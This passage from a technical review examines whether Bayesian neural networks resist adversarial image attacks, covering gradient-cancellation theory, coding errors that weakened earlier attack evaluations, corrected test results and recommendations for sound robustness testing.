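| Posterior samples | 0.976 | 0.558 |
| Posterior samples, prior that favours similar weights | 1.000 | 0.341 |

Sampling turned a confident mistake into an unconfident one, as expected from the theorem. The averaged model still gives the wrong label at that point, because it assigns that label a probability of 0.558. The Laplace approximation removed confident mistakes only by making the model unconfident in all its predictions.

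The prior in the bottom row encodes part of the symmetry. On a sphere every squared coordinate matters equally, so the weights should all be close to a common value. With this prior, the averaged model gave the right label even at the worst point the search found. Bekasov and Murray chose this prior because they knew how the data had been made. Gal and Smith acknowledge that identifying all the invariances of real data is very difficult, and Carbone and colleagues object that the condition is hard to check in practice.

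Gal and Smith answer that a low error rate on test pictures indicates that a network has learned suitable invariances. They show that a model with no errors must have the right invariances "almost everywhere", meaning everywhere except on sets of inputs so small that random test pictures never land in them. An attacker looks for those inputs. Bekasov and Murray's single model made fewer than one error per 100,000 ordinary points, but the search still found a point that it misclassified with a probability of 0.999.

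### A test on synthetic digits

Testing the link between uncertainty and familiarity requires knowing how probable each picture is, which nobody knows for real photographs. Gal and Smith therefore made their own dataset, Manifold MNIST. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each MNIST digit to two numbers and reconstructs the digit from them. They then placed a small bell curve on the pair of numbers for each zero, one and four. The sum of these curves is a known probability distribution, from which they drew 5,000 pairs and turned each into a picture.

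They then used HMC to sample from the posterior of LeNet, a small convolutional network. Its epistemic uncertainty was high for improbable pictures and low for common ones, which fits the argument. So does their finding that attacking an ordinary network made the pictures steadily less probable under the known distribution, even while the pictures still resembled the originals.

Finally, they attacked the HMC average with the momentum iterative method, which is similar to PGD but carries part of each step's gradient over to the next. The momentum method had won a 2017 competition for adversarial attacks. As a control, they added random noise of the same size.

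| Model | Budget | Labels changed by attack (%) | Labels changed by noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.1 | 52 | 3 |
| HMC average | 0.1 | 14 | 10 |
| Single network | 0.2 | 97 | 3 |
| HMC average | 0.2 | 32 | 23 |

The attack was only slightly more effective than noise against the HMC average. The average's predictions on the altered images were also uncertain, whereas the single network made wrong predictions with high confidence at the larger attack budget.

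However, the attack may have been weaker than it could have been, because at each step it used the gradient of one newly drawn network instead of averaging over many draws. The noise column also shows that, at a budget of 0.2, random noise changed nearly eight times as many of the Bayesian model's labels as of the single network's. This agrees with the poor results that Izmailov and colleagues later reported for HMC on noisy images.

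Approximations that need less computation violated the fourth premise more clearly. On real MNIST digits, Gal and Smith compared HMC with Monte Carlo dropout and found "holes" in the dropout uncertainty, regions far from any digit where the dropout networks still agreed. They searched for these holes without gradients and generated garbage images from them. The model classified 76% of these images with a probability above 0.9, but there were only 15 images. Averaging several separately trained dropout networks filled some of the holes.

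### Gradients that cancel

Bortolussi and colleagues start from the geometry of the data. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels, but most combinations of pixel values look like static. Pictures of digits differ in far fewer ways, such as slant, thickness and the shape of a loop, so one can think of them as lying on a manifold, a surface with far fewer than 784 dimensions. An attacker can move a picture along the surface, towards another plausible digit, or off it.

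According to their lemma, a very accurate network can be attacked only by moving inputs off the surface. If the network's loss is zero at every point of the surface, the loss doesn't change along it, so the gradient has no component in those directions. If the surface filled the input space around a picture, the gradient there would be zero and would give an attacker no direction in which to change the picture.

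This argument also applies to a single network that is easy to fool. Zero is the lowest value a loss can have, so wherever a smooth loss equals zero, its gradient is zero in every direction, both along the surface and off it. The slope of the network's output is more informative, because the output can change steeply in directions off the surface even when it is perfect on the surface. The later theorem deals with this slope.

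Since the training data lie on the surface, they don't determine the slope off it. Suppose the inputs are points in a plane and all the data lie on the horizontal axis. If a network computes the right answer $s(x_1)$ on the axis, then so do

$$f_1(x_1, x_2) = s(x_1) + 5x_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_2(x_1, x_2) = s(x_1) - 5x_2$$

because $x_2$ is 0 there. An attacker can fool either one by moving off the axis, up in one case and down in the other, but the average of the two is flat in that direction.

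Carbone and colleagues showed that every network has such a partner. They add a function that is zero everywhere on the surface but has the required slope at the picture under attack. An infinitely wide network can represent nearly any smooth function, so some parameter setting gives the modified function. Both networks fit the data equally well, so they have the same posterior probability if the prior favours neither. Carbone and colleagues concluded that the slopes cancel in the average.

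This step has a gap, because even if every network has a partner, the posterior can give one kind more probability than the other. If 80% of the posterior's probability were on networks like $f_1$ and 20% on networks like $f_2$, the average slope would be $0.8 \times 5 - 0.2 \times 5 = 3$. Bortolussi and colleagues, who include all of the earlier researchers, describe the earlier conclusion as a conjecture and note that it requires the two groups to have equal probability. They prove one case using Gaussian processes.

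### The Gaussian process theorem

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of inputs jointly follow a bell curve. Its kernel, $K(x, x')$, determines how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. A network with independent bell-curve priors on its weights turns into a Gaussian process as its layers become infinitely wide. The posterior average then has an exact formula:

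$$m(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, K(x, x_i)$$

The coefficients $a_i$ depend on the training data but not on $x$, so the average is a weighted sum of kernels, one for each training example. Let $v$ be a direction at right angles to the surface. If the kernel depends only on the dot product of its two inputs, $K(x, x') = g(x \cdot x')$, then the slope of the average in that direction is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, g'(x \cdot x_i)\,(v \cdot x_i) = 0$$

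Every term is zero because $x_i$ lies in the surface and $v$ is at right angles to it. The proof requires a flat surface through the origin, because otherwise no single direction is at right angles to all the training examples. Bortolussi and colleagues extend the result to kernels based on distance and to the kernels of fully connected networks. The result holds for any number of training examples, and in classification it applies to the score that the model converts into a probability.

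Symmetry also explains why this works. Reflecting the input space across the flat surface leaves the training examples in place and preserves all dot products, so it changes neither the likelihood nor the prior. Every function therefore has a mirror image with the same posterior probability and the opposite slope perpendicular to the surface. This gives opposite slopes equal weight, which the earlier argument did not establish.

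### Flat and curved surfaces

A common kernel shows what happens after a step of some size. The squared-exponential kernel is

$$K(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x - x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where the length scale $\ell$ is roughly the distance over which the function's values stay similar. Suppose an attacker moves a picture by a distance $\varepsilon$ straight off a flat surface. (Here $\varepsilon$ is the ordinary straight-line distance instead of the largest change to one pixel.) By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance to every training example grows by exactly $\varepsilon^2$, so every kernel in the sum shrinks by the same factor:

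$$m(x + \varepsilon v) = \exp\left(-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\ell^2}\right) m(x)$$

Say that a positive score means one class and a negative score the other, and that the picture starts with a score of 0.90.

| Step off the surface | Factor | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1ℓ | 0.995 | 0.90 |
| 0.5ℓ | 0.882 | 0.79 |
| ℓ | 0.607 | 0.55 |
| 2ℓ | 0.135 | 0.12 |

Small steps barely change the output, as the zero slope implies. Larger steps reduce the model's confidence but never change the output's sign, so the label stays correct at any distance. This protection is stronger than what the theorem guarantees and comes from the form of this kernel. For other kernels, the theorem only establishes that the slope is zero at the surface.

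On a curved surface, the squared distance to a training example is

$$\|x + \varepsilon v - x_i\|^2 = \|x - x_i\|^2 + \varepsilon^2 + 2\varepsilon\, v \cdot (x - x_i)$$

The last term is zero if the surface is flat, but varies between examples if it is curved. A step off the surface brings the picture closer to the examples that the surface bends towards, which increases their influence.

Three training points are enough to show the effect. A positive example lies at the bottom of a bowl-shaped curve, at $(0, 0)$, and two negative examples lie on its sides, at $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. With $\ell = 1$ and noiseless labels of +1 and −1, the coefficients are 2.16 for the positive example and −1.58 for each negative one. We then move a test point straight up from the positive example.

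| Step upwards | Score if all three points lay on a straight line | Score on the bowl |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | −0.14 |

On the bowl, the slope at the starting point is −1.16 instead of 0, and a step of 0.7 is enough to make the predicted label wrong. The altered point is still closer to the positive example (0.7 away) than to either negative example (1.04 away). So an exact posterior average over infinitely wide networks can have an adversarial direction that gradient descent would find immediately.

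Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately on curved surfaces, because with many kernels only nearby examples affect a prediction, and a small patch of a curved surface is nearly flat. In the bowl example, halving the length scale to 0.5 reduces the slope to −0.15. But each example then affects only predictions close to it, so the model needs many more examples to recognise new pictures. Gal and Smith's argument has the same trade-off between safety and the range of inputs the model will classify.

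Pictures of real digits do not lie on a flat surface. A flat surface would contain the midpoint between any two of its pictures, but the midpoint between a 1 drawn on the left and a 1 drawn on the right has two faint strokes and isn't a 1. MNIST comes closest to flatness at the border, where the pixels are black in every training picture. The theorem doesn't apply to an attacker who changes pixels in the middle of the picture.

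### A test on a line

Bortolussi and colleagues checked the theorem on data that meet its conditions. The inputs were points on the line $x_1 = x_2$ in the plane, and the networks learned to predict $x_1^2/5 - x_1$. They trained networks with one hidden layer by HMC and by ordinary gradient descent, then measured the average size of the slope perpendicular to the line at 70 points on it.

| Hidden units | HMC average | Ordinary training |
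|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.056 | 0.434 |
| 64 | 0.061 | 0.261 |
| 512 | 0.013 | 0.123 |

With 512 units, the slope off the line was about nine times smaller for HMC than for ordinary training, while the slopes along the line were similar, at about 1.2 and 1.5. The HMC figures assume label noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. When the researchers assumed 0.1 instead, HMC's slope off the line with 512 units was 0.048, so its advantage depended on the assumed noise level.

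On a flat surface, a network doesn't need infinite width for its average slope off the surface to be zero, although the researchers attribute the decline in the table to the networks' approach to infinite width. Izmailov and colleagues showed that, at any width, first-layer weights keep their prior distribution in directions that the training data never use. A network's slope off the surface is the sum, over its first-layer units, of each unit's off-surface weight times the output's sensitivity to that unit. These weights have no effect on the surface, so they are independent of the sensitivities, and the prior centres them on zero. Every term in the sum therefore averages to zero. If the prior had the same width along the surface and off it, an exact posterior would give a slope of 0 with either 16 or 512 units, and the remaining slopes probably come from imperfect sampling.

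Weight decay also makes the Bayesian average's advantage over ordinary training look less impressive. It shrinks a single network's off-surface weights to zero, so moving any distance off the surface leaves the output unchanged. The slope of 0.123 suggests that ordinary training had left some of the random starting weights in place, which weight decay would have removed. On perfectly flat data, a well-regularised single network is therefore at least as safe as the Bayesian average.

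The cancellation doesn't require an exact posterior either. If a pixel is always black, variational inference with independent Gaussians also leaves the weights attached to that pixel at their prior, so their contributions average to zero. Gal and Smith's argument depends more on the quality of the posterior because it requires the networks to disagree everywhere outside the balls.

For curved data, Carbone and colleagues used the half-moons dataset, two interlocking crescents in a plane. They trained HMC networks with 32 to 512 units per layer on 5,000 to 15,000 points, and the average loss gradient shrank as the networks and the training set grew. However, the gradients could have shrunk without any cancellation if the models became more accurate and confident. With cross-entropy and two classes, the loss gradient is the slope of the score multiplied by the probability given to the wrong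 class, so a network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.999 has a loss gradient only a thousandth of the score's slope.

### Why resampling the data gives no such protection

Bootstrap resampling, another way to obtain many networks, trains each network on a new set drawn at random from the original training set, so that some examples appear several times and others not at all. Statisticians often treat the resulting ensemble as an approximation to the posterior. Carbone and colleagues argue that this ensemble gives no protection off the surface, because every resampled training set lies on the same surface as the original. Resampling makes the networks disagree along the surface but introduces no variation in other directions.

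For instance, suppose again that the data lie on the horizontal axis of the plane, and that every network starts with a weight of 0.5 on $x_2$. Since $x_2$ is always 0, fitting the data doesn't change that weight, whichever examples are in the bootstrap sample. Without weight decay, all the networks keep a weight of 0.5, and so does their average. If the networks instead started with different random weights, some positive and some negative, the slopes would tend to cancel in the average. The random starts would provide that protection, and the bootstrap would add nothing to it.

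Carbone and colleagues cite the experiment on spheres as support. Bekasov and Murray trained 1,000 bootstrap models, and the highest probability of the wrong class fell only from 0.999 to 0.961. Under a second set of bootstrap models, the same point still had a probability of 0.957. With posterior samples, switching to a second set lowered the probability from 0.558 to 0.205, so that attack had exploited the particular samples more than the method. The search stayed on the spheres, so these results concern disagreement along the data surface. They show that the bootstrap is a poor substitute for the posterior, but they don't test the argument about directions off the surface.

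### What a zero average gradient leaves open

The theorem applies to the average over the whole posterior, and Bortolussi and colleagues note that the slopes of individual networks still vary. Under a squared-exponential kernel with prior variance 1 and length scale $\ell$, each sampled function has a random slope in every off-surface direction, with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\ell$, and data on a flat surface do not reduce this spread. With 100 independent off-surface directions, the slope along their steepest combination is about $10/\ell$. A sampled function with a score of 0.90 would then change sign after a step of about $0.09\ell$, although the full average never does.

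A defender can average only a limited number of networks. Averaging $S$ of them divides the typical slope by $\sqrt{S}$, so with 100 networks it is still about $1/\ell$. If the defender uses the same 100 networks for every prediction, an attacker who knows them can follow this slope. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that FGSM, which ignores the gradient's size, could succeed even when the gradient is tiny, as long as its signs are meaningful.

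A zero gradient at the original picture is also weak evidence of how the network behaves further away. The effects of the random off-surface weights cancel for a small enough step but not for a larger one, which is why the HMC average failed on noisy digits. An attacker can exploit this by starting from a random point within the budget, as PGD does, or by comparing the model's outputs for different inputs without computing gradients. Bortolussi and colleagues say that their theorem does not cover attacks without gradients. Feng and colleagues, whose attacks broke image classifiers sampled with HMC, doubt that the theorem explains the robustness reported for real networks, though they do not dispute it in the infinite limit.

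## Do real Bayesian networks keep their accuracy under attack?

Carbone and colleagues tested their cancellation argument on image classifiers, and the results seemed to strongly confirm it. They used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Their HMC networks had two hidden layers of 1,024 units, and their variational networks had three layers of 512. They attacked 500 pictures at a budget of 0.1, using FGSM and 15 steps of PGD, with gradients averaged over 250 sampled networks. For comparison, they also shifted every pixel up or down by 0.1 at random. The table gives the percentage of pictures still classified correctly.

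| Dataset and method | Random noise | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, variational inference | 95.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational inference | 74.4 | 83.4 | 91.6 |

In three of the four rows, random noise did more damage than either attack. Carbone and colleagues took this as evidence that the gradients had vanished, leaving the attacker with no useful direction. But it is also a classic symptom of gradient masking. Another symptom is that PGD did less damage than the one-step FGSM in three rows. The true robust accuracy of the HMC network on MNIST can't be 97.0%, because random noise within the same budget reduced its accuracy to 85.0%.

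Bortolussi and colleagues later ran new tests that included an ordinary network. All the networks had one hidden layer of 512 units. The budget was 0.1 for MNIST and 0.05 for Fashion-MNIST. They averaged gradients over 50 sampled networks and added the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, which searches for a small change that causes a mistake. The last three columns give the percentage of test pictures on which each attack failed.

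| Dataset and method | Accuracy without attack (%) | FGSM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 98.4 | 37.6 | 33.4 | 35.8 |
| MNIST, variational inference | 97.4 | 62.3 | 50.8 | 51.2 |
| MNIST, HMC | 91.4 | 87.6 | 86.4 | 85.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary training | 89.1 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 43.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational inference | 86.2 | 62.2 | 58.1 | 58.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 82.8 | 66.1 | 63.9 | 65.0 |

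HMC had a large advantage on MNIST and a smaller one on Fashion-MNIST, but on both datasets, the more robust a method was, the less accurate it was on unaltered pictures. Part of HMC's advantage may therefore come from fitting the data less closely and producing a smoother function. An ordinary network, regularised until its accuracy fell to 91.4%, would have been a useful comparison.

Bortolussi and colleagues argue that accuracy and robustness go together in BNNs. They trained more than 1,000 networks with different settings and measured how much FGSM changed the predicted probabilities. Among the HMC networks, the more accurate ones had predictions that changed less. Among accurate ordinary networks, predictions changed more as accuracy rose, and variational networks showed a weaker version of this trade-off. Because the researchers used different budgets for the three training methods,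 these results show trends within each method, but we can't use them to rank the methods.

They also tried ZOO, an attack that needs no access to gradients. It raises and lowers a pixel slightly and estimates the slope from the difference in the model's outputs. ZOO was much less effective against the BNNs than against ordinary networks, and least effective against HMC. This is better evidence than a gradient attack alone, but the budgets again differed between methods. Also, if a network is so confident that its output stays at exactly 1 when a pixel changes slightly, ZOO's estimated slope is zero too, so it can't tell which way to change the pixel.

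### The attacks after correction

Feng and colleagues found that errors in the public code behind the first set of experiments had weakened the attacks. They corrected the errors and attacked the networks again, using 40 steps of PGD instead of 15.

| MNIST network | Source | Without attack (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | Carbone | about 95 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| HMC | Feng | 95.9 | 11.6 | 2.2 |
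| Variational inference | Carbone | about 95 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Variational inference | Feng | 97.4 | 51.5 | 0.1 |

The 97.0% and 2.2% figures are not directly comparable, because the second attack could apparently change each pixel three times as much. Carbone and colleagues used a budget of 0.1. Feng and colleagues don't give a budget beside their results, but their appendix describes breaking the networks at 0.3. Some of the fall in accuracy must come from the larger budget.

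### Averaging the gradients

Carbone and colleagues' code averaged the networks' separate gradients instead of taking the gradient of the loss on their averaged prediction. This usually weakens an attack and can even push the input in the wrong direction.

Suppose a model averages two networks, and an attacker is deciding whether to brighten or darken one pixel. If each network's loss is cross-entropy with natural logarithms, its gradient is $-p'/p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the true class and $p'$ is the slope of $p$ with respect to the pixel's brightness.

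| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true class | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.455 |
| Slope of that probability as the pixel brightens | −0.1 | +0.05 | −0.025 |
| Gradient of the network's loss | +0.11 | −5.00 | −2.44 |

The averaged gradient is −2.44, so the attacker darkens the pixel. But the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss is $0.025 / 0.455 = +0.055$, so the attacker should brighten it. Darkening the pixel by 0.1 raises the averaged probability of the true class from 0.455 to 0.4575, while brightening it by 0.1 lowers that probability to 0.4525. FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's sign, so they change this pixel in the wrong direction.

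The second network, which is already wrong, dominates the average because a small change in a tiny probability is a large proportional change. The correct gradient gives each network a weight:

$$\nabla_x\left(-\ln \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} p_s\right) = \sum_{s} \frac{p_s}{\sum_r p_r}\, \nabla_x L_s$$

Here, $p_s$ is the probability that network $s$ assigns to the true class, and $L_s$ is its loss. The networks that still classify the picture correctly get most of the weight. In the example, the weights are 0.989 and 0.011, and $0.989 \times 0.11 - 0.011 \times 5.00$ gives the same +0.055.

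Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, derive a general form of this gradient, which is the average slope of the probability divided by the average probability. Estimating both averages from a limited sample of networks biases the result, because the average of a ratio isn't the ratio of the averages. They correct the bias by combining estimates from samples of different sizes.

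### Applying softmax twice

A classifier computes a score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Standard attack software expects scores and applies softmax itself. A BNN has to average probabilities, so it has already applied softmax, and the software applies it a second time.

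The second application makes the probabilities nearly equal. If a ten-class model gives the true class a probability of 1 and the others 0, the second softmax changes these to

$$\frac{e^1}{e^1 + 9e^0} = 0.23 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{e^0}{e^1 + 9e^0} = 0.085$$

With the second softmax, the attacker's loss is 1.46 when the model is certain of the right answer and 2.46 when it is certain of a wrong one, whereas the correct loss would start at 0 and have no upper limit. An attack that uses only the signs of the gradients can tolerate smaller gradients up to a point, but the second softmax also mixes in the gradients of the other classes, which can change some of the signs. Feng and colleagues found this error in the code for every paper they re-examined.

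### Gradients that round to zero

The networks in these experiments also produced very large scores. Suppose the true class has a score 200 higher than any other. Softmax gives each of the others a probability of about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$, which is too small for the 32-bit numbers that neural networks normally use. The computer rounds it to 0 and the true class's probability to exactly 1. The computed gradient is then zero, and FGSM leaves the picture unchanged.

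Feng and colleagues found that this happened for a large fraction of the pictures. That would help explain why random noise did more damage than the attacks, since noise changes every picture. They fixed the problem by dividing the scores by 100 while they built the adversarial inputs, then testing those inputs on the original network. In the example, this reduces the gap from 200 to 2. With two classes, the wrong one would then have a probability of 0.12, which is large enough to give a usable gradient.

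Rounding produces zero gradients even when the slopes of different networks don't cancel. This affects the theory as well as the measurement, because Carbone and colleagues had presented shrinking gradients as a sign of such cancellation. Rounding also gives no protection against an attacker who rescales the scores.

### Attacking a single sampled network

Feng and colleagues found another error in the code for *Robust Bayesian Neural Networks by Spectral Expectation Bound Regularization*, a 2021 defence by Jiaru Zhang and colleagues that adds a penalty to BNN training. The code computed the attack's gradient on one randomly drawn network instead of on the averaged prediction. Sampled networks can have opposite gradients, so a change to the input that fools one may make another more confident in the right answer.

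The PGD step size was also many thousands of times larger than the budget, so any pixel with a non-zero gradient jumped to one limit of its range at every step and could never take a value in between. Feng and colleagues reduced the step size to a tenth of the budget and computed the gradient from 20 sampled networks. Both columns of results below use the same budgets, so they differ only because of these corrections.

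| Budget | Attack | Accuracy with original code (%) | Accuracy after correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | FGSM | 44.2 | 24.0 |
| 0.16 | PGD, 15 steps | 11.4 | 4.2 |
| 0.3 | FGSM | 25.3 | 8.6 |
| 0.3 | PGD, 15 steps | 3.6 | 0.04 |

The corrections made every attack more effective, roughly halving this network's accuracy under FGSM at the smaller budget. But the network was only 11.4% accurate under PGD even with the original code, so the code's errors exaggerated robustness much less than those in Carbone and colleagues' experiments.

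### New tests on several kinds of BNN

Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks, using HMC, Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference over parameters and functions. They attacked the averaged prediction with 40 steps of PGD, drawing 10 networks from the posterior at each step, and measured accuracy with 100 networks. The perturbation budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST. The results below, in per cent, are for a four-layer convolutional network.

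| Method | MNIST: no attack | FGSM | PGD | Fashion-MNIST: no attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3 | 21.4 | 0.6 | 92.3 | 32.8 | 6.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4 | 10.2 | 0.5 | 93.0 | 18.5 | 5.4 |
| Variational, parameters | 99.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 92.6 | 14.0 | 5.5 |
| Variational, functions | 99.3 | 41.9 | 0.6 | 92.6 | 23.9 | 5.5 |
| Ordinary training | 99.3 | 37.2 | 1.1 | 92.3 | 34.7 | 8.0 |

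Every BNN was slightly less accurate under PGD than the ordinary network. The differences are too small to suggest that averaging does harm, but there is no sign of the protection that earlier papers reported.

The Fashion-MNIST results also allow a fairer comparison with those papers, because Carbone and colleagues used the same budget of 0.1 as Feng and colleagues. Under PGD, Carbone and colleagues reported 82.6% for HMC and 91.6% for variational inference, while Feng and colleagues got 6.7% and 5.5%. The architectures and the number of PGD steps differed, but a larger budget can't explain this gap.

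On CIFAR-10's colour photographs, Feng and colleagues used ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, and the common attack budget of 8 brightness levels. HMC would have needed too much computation for a network this large.

| Method | No attack (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.1 | 26.5 | 4.2 |
| Variational, parameters | 94.8 | 37.2 | 5.3 |
| Variational, functions | 93.5 | 43.9 | 5.2 |
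| Ordinary training | 93.5 | 24.0 | 4.7 |

Function-space variational inference raises accuracy under FGSM from 24.0% to 43.9%, but PGD removes almost all of that advantage. The BNNs made the one-step attack less effective, perhaps because their gradients change direction more over short distances, without eliminating the adversarial inputs that a multi-step search can find.

### Smaller budgets and better posteriors

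An attack budget of 0.3 is large enough to break every network without special protection, so it could hide a real difference between two weak defences. Feng and colleagues therefore tried a range of smaller budgets too. They varied the prior's width, the learning rate, the weight decay and the length of training, and plotted each method's highest and lowest accuracy. At small budgets, these choices and the random seed made a large difference, but the BNNs had no marked advantage over ordinary networks.

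This makes the results of Bortolussi and colleagues harder to interpret. They compared one HMC network with one ordinary network at a budget of 0.1, where training settings can greatly affect robustness. Their formula for FGSM also averages the networks' gradients, so the attack had at least one of the known weaknesses. However, they used a different code repository from the one Feng and colleagues examined, so it is unclear whether the other errors affected their figures. Bortolussi and colleagues do not cite the re-examination, and Feng and colleagues did not rerun the later tests. The 86.4% figure for HMC on MNIST is therefore unconfirmed. The test is worth repeating with an attack on the averaged prediction and an ordinary network of equal accuracy.

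The quality of the sampling is another reason for caution about both sides' results. Feng and colleagues ran HMC on 10,000 MNIST digits, discarded 100 draws and kept the next 100, taking 20 steps for each draw. Bortolussi and colleagues also took 20 steps per draw. Izmailov and colleagues took thousands of times more in their large HMC study, although the architectures and step sizes differed. Such short runs as the first two may have explored only a small part of the posterior. Feng and colleagues' paper also gives inconsistent accuracies for its sampler on ordinary digits, around 96% in its description of the training and 99.3% in its results.

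Their HMC network had only about 100,000 parameters, and they acknowledge that the robustness of larger ones is an open question. They do not dispute the cancellation theorem, but they reject the inference that it protects the networks people can train.

### Other evidence on the posterior and the prior

Arno Blaas had reached a similar conclusion in his 2021 doctoral thesis, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Machine Learning Models*. According to Feng and colleagues, he compared an HMC network with an ordinary one on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and found no difference in robustness. They describe this as the first negative evidence about BNNs in the literature.

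Blaas and Roberts (2021), in *The Effect of Prior Lipschitz Continuity on the Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, asked whether a better prior would help. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input, so a network with a small constant is hard to fool with small alterations. For a typical network, the constant is at most the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input. Halving all the weights in a network with three layers of weights therefore reduces this limit to an eighth. A narrow prior favours small weights, so it should make the network more robust.

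Feng and colleagues report that Blaas and Roberts found this effect in three-layer networks trained with variational inference. Narrow priors made the networks more robust but unable to fit the data, while wide priors let them fit the data but made them less robust. Ordinary networks have a similar trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and weight decay shrinks their weights much as a narrow prior does. The benefit of a narrow prior is therefore not evidence that averaging over the posterior makes networks more robust.

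Two other papers from 2021 claimed that variational inference made larger image classifiers more robust, though one found only a marginal improvement. Neither team released its code, so Feng and colleagues could not check whether the same errors had weakened the attacks in these papers.

### Attacks that see only the predicted label

Errors in computing gradients can't affect an attack that never uses the model's gradients or probabilities. Galinkin (2021), in *Who’s Afraid of Thomas Bayes?*, tried two attacks that use only the label a model returns. The boundary attack starts from a heavily altered picture that the model misclassifies. It then moves the picture closer to the original in random steps, undoing any step that makes the model classify it correctly. HopSkipJump is similar but uses the model's labels near the boundary between classes to estimate which direction to move.

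Galinkin attacked two architectures, each with and without Monte Carlo dropout. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower figures mean a more robust network.

| Dataset and architecture | HopSkipJump: ordinary | HopSkipJump: dropout | Boundary: ordinary | Boundary: dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 58 | 52 | 52 | 50 |
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 64 | 66 | 70 | 62 |
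| CIFAR-10, LeNet-5 | 94 | 85 | 92 | 87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 69 | 60 | 71 | 57 |

Galinkin concluded that the two kinds of network were about equally vulnerable, but the attacks succeeded less often against dropout in seven of the eight comparisons, by about six percentage points on average. Each success rate came from 100 runs, so chance alone could typically move it by about five points, but the consistency suggests a small real effect.

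Dropout could have that effect without removing adversarial inputs, because a dropout network can give different answers to the same picture, which makes its decision boundary harder to trace. An attacker could compensate by querying the network several times with each picture and taking the most common answer. Galinkin gave no perturbation budget, so the success rates can't be compared with robust accuracy in the other studies. They do show that an attacker who knows nothing about a network's parameters can often fool it, with or without dropout.

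### How to attack a BNN properly

From the errors they found, Feng and colleagues drew up seven recommendations for anyone who tests a BNN's robustness:

1. Attack the loss of the averaged prediction instead of the average of the networks' losses.
2. Check whether the model returns scores or probabilities, and remove the softmax from the attack's loss if the model has already applied it.
3. Fix the normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network, so that they don't adapt to the test batch. Leave dropout and other random components on.
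4. Monitor the gradients throughout the attack. They should never shrink to zero when the target is accuracy.
5. Increase the budget until the model breaks, then look for masked gradients. If it doesn't break, attack a single network with parameters from the posterior, or several fixed samples.
6. If PGD still fails, use a stronger standard suite such as AutoAttack, which combines several kinds of attack.
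7. Design the attack for the whole system. If the system rejects uncertain predictions, for example, attack its uncertainty as well as its accuracy.

The fifth is a check on the evaluator as well as the model. On MNIST, no classifier can tell the pictures apart at a budget above 0.5, so high robust accuracy there would prove that the attack was faulty. Feng and colleagues did not need AutoAttack for their own tests because PGD had already broken every network.

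Arce and colleagues took the last recommendation further by designing attacks specifically for Bayesian predictions. The attacker chooses a target for either a particular quantity, such as the average predicted value, or the whole posterior predictive distribution. The attack then samples from the model and changes the input to bring the prediction closer to that target. It works for regression, where the output is a number, as well as for classification.

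They tested it on a small BNN that predicts the quality of white wine from 11 chemical measurements. The network had one hidden layer of three units, and they sampled its parameters with NUTS, a version of HMC that sets its own path lengths. In their scenario, a winery reports slightly false measurements to a rating agency to raise the wine's estimated value from about 1.4 to 3. Changing the measurements by a straight-line distance of 0.5 was enough, while a one-step attack modelled on FGSM needed a larger change and was less reliable.

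An attacker who had the training data but did not know the architecture did almost as well as one who knew everything about the model. Attackers with less information typically missed the target value of 3 by more.

| What the attacker has | Typical distance from the target |
|---|---|
| The 7 most informative measurements | 0.43 |
| A third of the training data | 0.73 |
| The 7 least informative measurements | 1.36 |

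This kind of failure differs from a misclassified digit. A person can see that an altered 7 is still a 7, but a wine that really had the false measurements might be better, so the network's prediction could be reasonable and only its input wrong. Even in its ideal form, the cancellation theorem does not protect against this, because it applies only to changes that move an input off the surface where the data lie. If a winery reports the measurements of a plausible, better wine, the input stays on that surface.

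## Can uncertainty reveal that an input has been tampered with?

A defender who can't stop a model from mislabelling altered pictures might still be able to detect them. In detection by threshold, the defender measures how much the sampled networks disagree about each picture and rejects it if the disagreement exceeds a chosen limit. Lowering the limit catches more altered pictures but also rejects more ordinary ones. The method therefore works only if altered pictures cause clearly more disagreement than ordinary ones, even when the attacker tries to keep disagreement low.

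Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, measured disagreement by the variance of the networks' predictions:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} \|p_s\|^2 - \Big\|\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} p_s\Big\|^2$$

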